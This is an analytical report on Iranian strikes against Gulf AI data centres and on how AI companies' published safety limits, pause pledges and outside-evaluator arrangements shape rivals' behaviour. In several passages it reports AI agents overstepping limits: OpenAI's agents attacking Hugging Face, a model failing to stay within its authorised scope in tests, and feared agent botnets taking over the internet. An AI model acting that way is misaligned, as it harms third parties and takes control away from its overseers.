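RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the Emirati data centres on purpose, and offers three explanations that could all be true. The first is economic. The Gulf states have spent years presenting themselves as safe places to invest, and American technology companies drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so an attack on an Amazon building hurts both Abu Dhabi and Trump. The second is military. American and Israeli forces use commercial cloud services, and an attack might weaken them or reveal which buildings they depend on, though RUSI doubts Iran knew whether these buildings were used for military work. The third is that Iran wanted to make the public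 more aware of the war by disrupting everyday services such as payments.

Only the first explanation fits the threat against Stargate UAE. The campus was unfinished, so destroying it would not have disrupted banking or military operations. MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposal for states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, includes strikes on data centres as a step towards stopping a dangerous AI project. Iran, however, threatened the campus to deter attacks on its power plants.

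Whether such attacks are legal depends on who uses the data centre. An attacker may lawfully target one that an army owns or runs, but not one that serves only civilians. Cloud data centres are hard to classify because providers do not publish lists of their customers and can move a customer's work between buildings. RUSI explains that even if some of the work is military, the military benefit of an attack has to exceed the harm to civilians, including lost data and failures in other services. The Guards told state media that they had attacked to find out what role the facilities played in supporting enemy forces. This weakens their legal position because it implies they did not know beforehand whether the buildings were lawful targets.

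The law also generally forbids attacks on the power plants that Iran wanted to protect, unless an army uses them (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026). In April, each side was therefore threatening the other with attacks on facilities that are normally off-limits.

### How the earlier strikes affected the later threat

By 3 April Iran had shown that it was able and willing to hit an American-owned data centre in the Gulf. The strike in Bahrain especially strengthened Iran's credibility, because the Guards had publicly stated a condition and then claimed, within two days, to have punished the other side for ignoring it. In the compliance inequality, this raised p, the chance of punishment that Washington would expect if it bombed the power plants.

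It also raised q, the chance of losing data centres even if Washington left the power plants alone. Iran had attacked Amazon on the second day of the war, and again in April over assassinations. Suppose American officials thought Iran had a 50% chance of destroying Stargate UAE if the United States bombed the plants and a 35% chance if it did not. On a $30 billion campus, sparing the plants would save $4.5 billion on average. If Iran had never attacked a data centre, officials might have put the second chance at zero. Sparing the plants would then save $15 billion on average, provided they still put the first chance at 50%. The UAE and the companies would bear most of the loss, so the American government would count only part of either figure.

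Showing a particular building also made the threat easier to check. The Guards could claim to have kept their word by hitting any of the many offices and server halls of the 18 companies on the list. With a single site, anyone with satellite pictures can see whether Iran followed through, so Iran has more to lose by backing down. The site's location was not public, so the video also suggested that Iran had done the work needed to plan an attack. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

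But revealing a target is an odd way to prove an intention to hit it. A government that plans to attack loses surprise and gives the defender time to bring in interceptors, while a bluffer loses nothing, which is the opposite of a costly signal. Iran had also left itself a way out. Zolfaghari threatened a whole class of companies and, according to Ynet, the video zoomed in on the site without naming it, so Iran could hit something else and still say that it had done what it promised.

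### Whether the threat protected the power plants

The threat had little chance to fail in the spring, because only four days passed between the video and the ceasefire. Trump had also put off attacks on power plants on 23 March, eleven days before the video, so something other than the threat was already holding him back. That restraint may have been only partial. The Week's *Was Iran’s energy infrastructure targeted despite Trump’s no-strike decision?* (2026) cites a claim by an Iranian agency close to the Guards that air strikes hit two gas facilities within hours of his announcement. Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility.

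July was a much better test. In mid-June the two governments had signed an interim deal in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz in return for limited sanctions relief, according to Argus Media. The deal collapsed in early July after attacks on ships. On 14 July Trump said he would start hitting Iran's power plants and bridges the following week unless Iran negotiated (Turan, 2026, *Trump says US to hit Iran's power plants, bridges next week*).

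He did not wait that long, and by 17 July American aircraft were hitting bridges and energy sites, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Desalination plants, a vital source of Mideast drinking water, come under attack* (Gambrell and Ezzidin, 2026) reports that Iran's energy ministry admitted "attacks on power infrastructure" that day, and that on 18 July state television reported a strike on an electricity and desalination plant on the southern coast. American commanders listed only military targets in their summaries, so the reports of damage to the grid are mostly Iranian. Those reports continued for weeks, and on 1 September Iran's grid company said that strikes had hit several parts of the network in Hormozgan province, according to PBS.

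The April threat therefore failed to prevent American strikes on Iran's electricity supply, though it might have limited the damage. The reports concern the south and the coast, whereas Trump had threatened to knock out every power plant in the country. On 22 July he was still promising to destroy "ONE BRIDGE OR POWER PLANT" for each ship Iran fired at, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 145*, so he evidently still had many targets left. But he had a reason to spare some plants whatever Iran threatened, because he could use the threat of destroying them as leverage.

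Iran carried out some of its threats. It damaged power and desalination plants in Kuwait on 17 and 18 July. On 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, in response to American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin (AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*). No independent source confirmed this. The Guards had already claimed in April to have destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain, and BTW Media found that the company's service there was already down and that its status page showed no new damage, so a strike on it would have been an easy way for Iran to appear consistent.

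There is no sign that Iran hit Stargate UAE, although it fired at targets elsewhere in the country that month. On 13 August an executive at Khazna, the company building the data centres, said that work had continued without delays, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Iran may have expected the UAE to shoot its missiles down, or preferred not to give Abu Dhabi a reason to join the war. It may also have wanted the campus intact so that it could keep threatening to destroy it. By 22 July the threats had changed. An Iranian military source quoted in Press TV's *Iran will destroy multiple energy facilities for every bridge, power plant struck* (2026) promised to hit several regional energy facilities for each Iranian bridge or power plant attacked.

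### Other reasons for American restraint

The ceasefire and the talks explain American restraint in the spring better than the video threatening Stargate does. That restraint lasted about as long as the truce and ended when the truce collapsed. The threat to Stargate still stood in July, and the campus was worth more than in April because its builders had installed more equipment and the UAE had received its first shipment of advanced chips. If fear for the campus had kept the United States from attacking the power plants in April, it should have been a stronger deterrent in July.

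Pressure from Gulf governments is harder to judge. They had good reason to ask Washington to leave the plants alone, since Iran was promising to retaliate in kind and Kuwait gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination. If they did ask, Iran's threat may have worked by leading them to press Washington, in which case Gulf pressure would not be a competing explanation. A dated request from Abu Dhabi that mentioned the Stargate campus would be good evidence of this. A request about only water and oil would suggest that the threat to the campus added little.

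High oil prices do not seem to have stopped Trump. Oil passed $86 a barrel on 17 July and $95 on 22 July, while American aircraft were hitting the infrastructure in question. When the strikes damaged the Hormozgan grid, American petrol cost $4.10 a gallon, nearly a dollar more than a year earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in September that American stocks of advanced interceptors had shrunk and that the war was unpopular. These pressures were probably worse in September than in April, so although they might explain a pause, they cannot easily explain why Washington held back in April and attacked later.

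Records of how American officials chose targets would settle most of this. Without them, it would help to know whether the United States moved air defences to the campus before it began hitting the grid. If it did, officials took the threat seriously and accepted the risk.

### Who defends a private data centre in a partner state

Before the war, Washington had said a good deal about what the UAE must do to get American chips, including cutting its AI ties with China and investing in American data centres. It had said much less about protecting data centres in the UAE. In an October 2025 executive order, the United States promised to treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. The UAE was only a "major defense partner", a status that carries no promise to fight. Gekker and colleagues proposed a public posture on attacks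 against AI assets to fill this kind of gap.

A promise to retaliate probably would not have protected Amazon. The United States was already bombing Iran when the drones took off, so Iran had little extra punishment to fear for hitting a data centre. The order on Qatar also did not prevent Iranian missile attacks there. In July, one day after the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, Trump announced a red line about ships rather than data centres.

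During a war, interceptors protect a building better than declarations do. The researcher Dennis Murphy described commercial data centres as large, fairly fragile and without air defences of their own, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). Somebody has to pay for those defences, and RUSI asks, but does not answer, whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres on their territory and what the owners would owe in return.

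In practice the UAE has taken on much of the work of protecting the data centres. Its ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that the country was reviewing its data centres and would "harden what needs hardening", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He also said the country was "all in on American tech". In September six people told Reuters that the first phase of the campus would go ahead with some extra protection, but that the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country instead, with interceptors, jamming equipment and some underground halls. They said the most sensitive data might be stored inside mountains. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

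Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents this as an Iranian victory. It is partly right, because the war seems to have caused the change, which will be expensive. Each new site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and splitting up chips can slow the training of large models, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains. But "dismantle" is too strong for a project whose first phase is still being built. Emirati officials also began their review soon after the first missiles landed, so the March strikes probably influenced them more than the April video.

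Amazon had fewer options. It waived fees for customers in the UAE and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most customers in Bahrain had done so before a second zone there failed in April. In September Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three Emirati zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It is replacing equipment in the UAE, but for Bahrain it has promised only an update in early 2027.

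The effect on investment is less clear. DataCentreNews UK reported in April that insurers and lenders were reassessing the region and that some investors were considering northern Europe, India and Southeast Asia, but it named none of them. Khazna's customers wanted to know whether it was still building. On 2 November OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati state oil company announced a partnership to use AI in running oil fields, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). The partnership shows that OpenAI still wants Emirati business, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would put another $30 billion of equipment within range of Iranian drones. In late October it was still unclear how far the first phase had got.

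### The threat comes back

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, returned to the subject in October. He said that undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities were not yet on Iran's list of targets but that many of them would be destroyed if war resumed (Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*). The claim that they were not yet targets was hard to believe after the strikes on Amazon and the list of 18 companies, but it makes sense as an attempt to restore the assurance that the buildings would be safe as long as Washington stayed out. The threat cannot explain the pause in American strikes at that time, because Trump had already announced the pause, which was to last until the midterm elections on 3 November (360.ru's *Иран пригрозил уничтожить дата-центры США в регионе в ответ на удары*).

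In a CNN interview published on 29 November, Rezaei repeated the threat, this time aiming it at American savers. He said "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet" and predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929, but he named no site. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* notes that Trump had already called a return to war "highly unlikely" earlier that month. If Trump now stays out, Rezaei will therefore have little basis for claiming that the threat deterred him.

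Experts who spoke to CNN doubted that attacks in the Gulf could cause anything like the crash Rezaei described, and much of the damage would fall on the Gulf states. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* cites International Energy Agency figures showing that the United States is likely to have about half of the world's data-centre market by 2030. Rezaei may also have overestimated American public support for data centres. Voters in the November elections had favoured restrictions on them in 40 of 41 local contests, and IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reported that some social media users replied to him by suggesting facilities in the United States.

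## The limits AI companies publish and how their competitors respond

An AI company's published safety limit mainly restricts the company itself, unlike a government's red line, which usually restricts others. The company says how dangerous a model would have to be before it would protect the model better, delay it or stop work on it. Competitors still have reason to study the limit, because a company that stops gives them time to catch up.

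### A threshold, a safeguard and a promise to stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without safeguards against misuse. The Critical level covers new kinds of threat, such as a model that can break into many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

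Competitors learn from a company's published threshold which capabilities it fears. When the company announces that a model has crossed the threshold, they also learn how good the model is, so the announcement can also serve as an advertisement. Outsiders can rarely check the claim. OpenAI relies partly on "holistic judgment", and its leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group. Anthropic had trouble judging its own models. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either (Anthropic, 2026).

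Safeguards are easier to check, at least in part. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how companies show good intentions, uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A company cannot easily fake a model's refusals, because a competitor can buy access and test the model, but it could more easily overstate the security around its model weights.

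The promise to stop is the hardest part to believe, because it matters only when a model is very capable, which is when the company would lose the most by stopping. The promise also gives the company a reason to deny that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic used this as an argument for rewriting its own policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

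OpenAI's promise was tested on 7 August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also held off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, until 28 August. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

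OpenAI may have followed its own policy, since the 2025 text lets work resume once the company has specified the safeguards. The limit may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with an attack that its own agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a competitor who had expected "Critical" to mean a long stop would have learned that work can resume within a few weeks.

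### Two signals of caution in 2023

Before most companies had such frameworks, they signalled caution in other ways. CSET's 2023 brief compared two of them. One was the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Researchers welcomed the card, but CSET thought ChatGPT had overshadowed it, making it less convincing as evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier without publishing comparable tests, presumably because customers were already using the model behind it. After that release, competitors hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Google did this before the system card came out, so the episode shows how strongly a product can affect competitors but not whether the card could have calmed them.

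Anthropic held back an early version of its Claude model in 2022. According to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, CSET thought this showed a willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said he had feared starting an arms race (Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*).

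A delay that loses sales is better evidence of caution than a document. But competitors could hardly respond to a product they had not seen, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Amodei also has an interest in the story, because it presents Anthropic's late start as a sacrifice. Anthropic was a young company and might have had other reasons to wait.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. According to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The Decoder, citing The New Yorker, reported that Altman then spoke to board members one at a time about replacing Toner, and that they later found he had misrepresented what some of them thought. He reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The board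 dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat.

The paper was at most the trigger for Altman's firing. Fortune (2024) reported Toner as saying that the directors who fired him had concluded over several years that they could not believe what he told them. The quarrel suggests that Altman cared when someone compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, particularly with a regulator watching, but it is weak evidence that the comparison changed how OpenAI released its models.

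### Promises that depend on a competitor

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes an unusual promise to competitors. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

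If a leading developer believed OpenAI would keep its promise to stop competing with it, the developer could take more time over safety. But competitors could not safely rely on the promise, because OpenAI would decide whether a project was careful enough and close enough to building AGI to qualify, and OpenAI's investors stood to lose a great deal if one did.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it might change its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system with weaker protections (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. For any such change, the framework requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards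 more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

The full clause also applies if a competitor merely *develops* such a system. OpenAI would find that much harder to confirm, because companies use some of their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. The policy had always contained an exception, though many people took the commitment as an unconditional promise to pause. Williams and Freund trace the exception to a footnote in the 2023 version about an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any developer was about to pass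 one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The new policy dropped the promise. Anthropic said that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also cited uncertainty over its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the kind of binding that Schelling had recommended.

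In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promises some things whatever its competitors do, including keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress through automated research.

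| What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

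Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision open. It promises to delay when it is in the lead, so a competitor that boasts of being close behind weakens Anthropic's obligation to wait, even if the boast is only meant for investors.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

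### What two companies can see of each other

A clause that amounts to "we relax if you do" combines a threat with an assurance. Suppose two developers have each announced that they will relax their safeguards if the other does. Each earns 10 a quarter while both keep strict safeguards. If one relaxes alone, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both relax, each earns 6, because accidents put customers off.

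If each company can see within a quarter what the other is doing, the clause gives both a reason to keep their safeguards strict. A company that relaxes its safeguards earns 14 in the first quarter and 6 in each of the next three, or 32 over the year, compared with 40 for staying strict. If the other company takes three quarters to notice, relaxing earns 14 three times and 6 once, or 48. Each company then has a reason to relax quietly, and both may end up with weak safeguards.

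Two honest companies can also gradually weaken their safeguards by mistake. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor can prevent this only if OpenAI knows how protective the competitor is. Suppose both companies make this promise and start at 80 on a scale where 100 is the strictest. Each is willing to go as low as one point above where it thinks the other is. If both judge the other's position correctly, neither moves down.

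Now suppose each underrates the other by 10 points because it cannot see the other's internal precautions. The first thinks the second is at 70, so it moves down to 71. The second thinks the first is at 61, so it moves down to 62. The first then moves to 53 and the second to 44. At each step, the company that moves believes it is still the more careful one.

In the compliance inequality, slow detection lowers p, the chance that relaxing will bring a response, and misreading raises q, the chance of a response to a company that has done nothing. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation makes misreading less likely, but confirmation takes time, which helps a company that relaxes in secret. The requirement to announce any change is more clearly useful because it lets the competitor correct a mistake before responding to it.

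Anthropic's clauses carry a different risk. Two companies with its policy could both keep to weaker duties even if each would willingly take on stricter ones alongside the other. This is because Anthropic takes on its stricter duties only when it has good evidence about its competitors, whereas OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place unless it has good evidence against one. Better information would help in all these cases, and the embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit in September 2026 could supply some of it.

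### Whether competitors copied the limits

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top". Eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic takes some of the credit and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

The footnotes in OpenAI's policy are direct evidence that the companies read each other's policies. In them, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks. But governments were also asking for such documents. Britain asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to produce frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May. Copying an expensive safeguard is better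 evidence of influence than publishing a similar document. Anthropic says some companies have added filters against bioweapons requests similar to its own, though they may have added them because their models had become dangerous enough to need them.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, adds a legal penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to follow the safety frameworks it requires them to publish. The penalty is small for companies of this size, but it makes them slightly less free to break their commitments and also gives them a reason to promise less.

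Both companies have since separated their legal duties from their voluntary promises. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI does something similar for the EU's AI Act in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where its practices go beyond the law. A competitor who wants to know what a company could be fined for breaking should therefore start with the compliance document. The promises about pausing and about competitors are mostly in the voluntary frameworks.

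### The military uses Anthropic refused

Two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to drop two limits on how the US defence department could use its models. In July 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 it wanted to use their models for all lawful purposes. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which he thought current models were too unreliable to power. He said the department had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

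Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department had no interest in either use but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. So the two sides were arguing more about who would decide than about what the department planned to do. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

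That night Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the department's classified network. He said it banned domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and he asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. The wording OpenAI published was looser than his description. It allowed all lawful purposes, and it ruled out using the models to direct autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they then stood, so later changes would not weaken the limits. A few days later it added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

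Anthropic's limits did not change its customer's position. The department replaced the company with a supplier whose terms it preferred, and Anthropic sued in March. By April, a court in California had provisionally blocked the government's measures, while an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend a related designation.

The effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. It took the work but wrote in limits on the same two subjects and tightened one of them under criticism. It may have wanted those limits anyway, and some of its employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, so the pressure did not come only from a competitor's example. Some consumers also responded, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, though the publicity alone might have put it there.

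Anthropic had just given up a promise that would have made it lose ground to competitors, yet it kept two limits even though it lost a powerful customer as a result. These were narrower and easier to check, because they concerned what a contract would allow and the other party knew at once that Anthropic had refused. A competitor trying to predict Anthropic's behaviour should probably give more weight to such specific refusals than to a general promise to stop when models become too dangerous.

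### Marketing, or a price

Sceptics see published limits as marketing. A company can present its product as frighteningly powerful, and itself as responsible enough to handle it, without losing sales. Publishing a framework is hardly a costly signal in Yoder's sense, since a dozen companies with very different records have done it.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a mixed case. In April 2026 it published a 244-page system card for the model, its most capable so far, but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities (University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*). It gave selected technology companies access so that they could improve their defences, and later extended access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic gave up public sales for a time, but it also publicised an exceptionally capable model and gave valuable customers access to it, which a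 company interested only in money might have done too.

The dispute with the defence department is harder to explain as marketing. Anthropic could not have known that consumers would take its side, and the designation threatened its business with every military supplier. Amodei listed the threats in his statement, so he knew the risk when he refused.

OpenAI also gave something up when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision fits OpenAI's published limits, which call for safeguards against models that act on their own against their developers' wishes. The framework accepts consistent instruction-following as one argument that a model is safe, and these test results would have undermined that argument.

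But a company with no framework might have held the model back too. Customers do not want a product that goes beyond its instructions, and after the attack on Hugging Face, another incident could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. How much OpenAI loses also depends on how long the delay lasts, and it would lose little in a few weeks.

Published limits may have more effect inside a company than outside it. Anthropic says its policy forced it to develop better filters, because it could not otherwise have released its models on schedule. If something similar happened at OpenAI, the framework gave staff who wanted to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra a rule to cite. Competitors would see only that the model had not been released, and would have to guess whether OpenAI had kept a promise or built a model that did not work well enough to sell.

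## The September 2026 call to slow AI development, as heard by rival companies and by Beijing

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and asking Washington to keep China behind while they did. His competitors responded mostly to the first request, and the Chinese government mostly to the second.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because, he wrote, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. When others called for a pause in 2023,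 he had seen little use for the extra time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make their models safe and giving outsiders time to confirm it. He said this did not mean halting training, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.
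2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* counts four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

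Amodei was blunter about China, writing that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the United States and ..." (quoted in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He also wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*), almost the same words Jake Sullivan had used in 2022. Yet Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

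### Why competitors found it easy to agree

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the main dissenter, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

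Altman's reply on pacing contained little news. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for the ability to pace frontier AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The September endorsements also committed the companies to little. A company could praise the essay and continue at full speed, because the second step would bind nobody until the companies had negotiated limits with the government's permission. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* similarly noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

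Musk endorsed the call, but he later described something quite different. He said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the incident that worried Amodei, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would suit a company that is behind, which could keep catching up in research while the leaders delayed their products.

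Critics asked what the leading company stood to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed limit on everyone's pace would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, so the leader has a reason to propose one even if it isn't especially worried about safety. A leader who was frightened would propose the same thing, so a competitor could infer little about Amodei's motives from the proposal for joint limits and would learn more from what Anthropic did alone.

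### What the companies had done by December

By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

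In the language of costly signals, the office space and staff time are installment costs, though fairly small for a company of this size. Giving up the veto matters more. A developer that was ignoring its own safety policy would have a lot to fear from six outsiders who could say so in public, so Anthropic's agreement to these terms is some evidence that it is following its policy. Its arrangements with other evaluators are weaker evidence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

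The companies had not offered these terms easily. Reuters reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Both companies choose their own evaluators.

OpenAI had not yet fulfilled its matching pledge in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed a White House accord that provides for independent evaluation. Meta could sign it without contradicting Zuckerberg, because a company can admit evaluators and still build as fast as it likes. In early December, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* called the evaluator pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but judged that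 they had "not entirely survived contact with reality", since the companies were not giving the full access they had promised. METR's restricted view of Anthropic's models supports part of that criticism. A company could reasonably want to protect its architecture, but evaluators who cannot see it may find some risks harder to judge.

The second step had become a proposal for legislation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. By then, the companies' public September agreement had produced one working arrangement for outside scrutiny, at the company that proposed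 it, and no industry-wide limit on speed.

### Beijing's replies

The first Chinese reply came on 13 September, in an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. It said that the essay appeared to be about global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes the newspaper as saying that the real aims included preserving Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and shutting China out of global AI governance.

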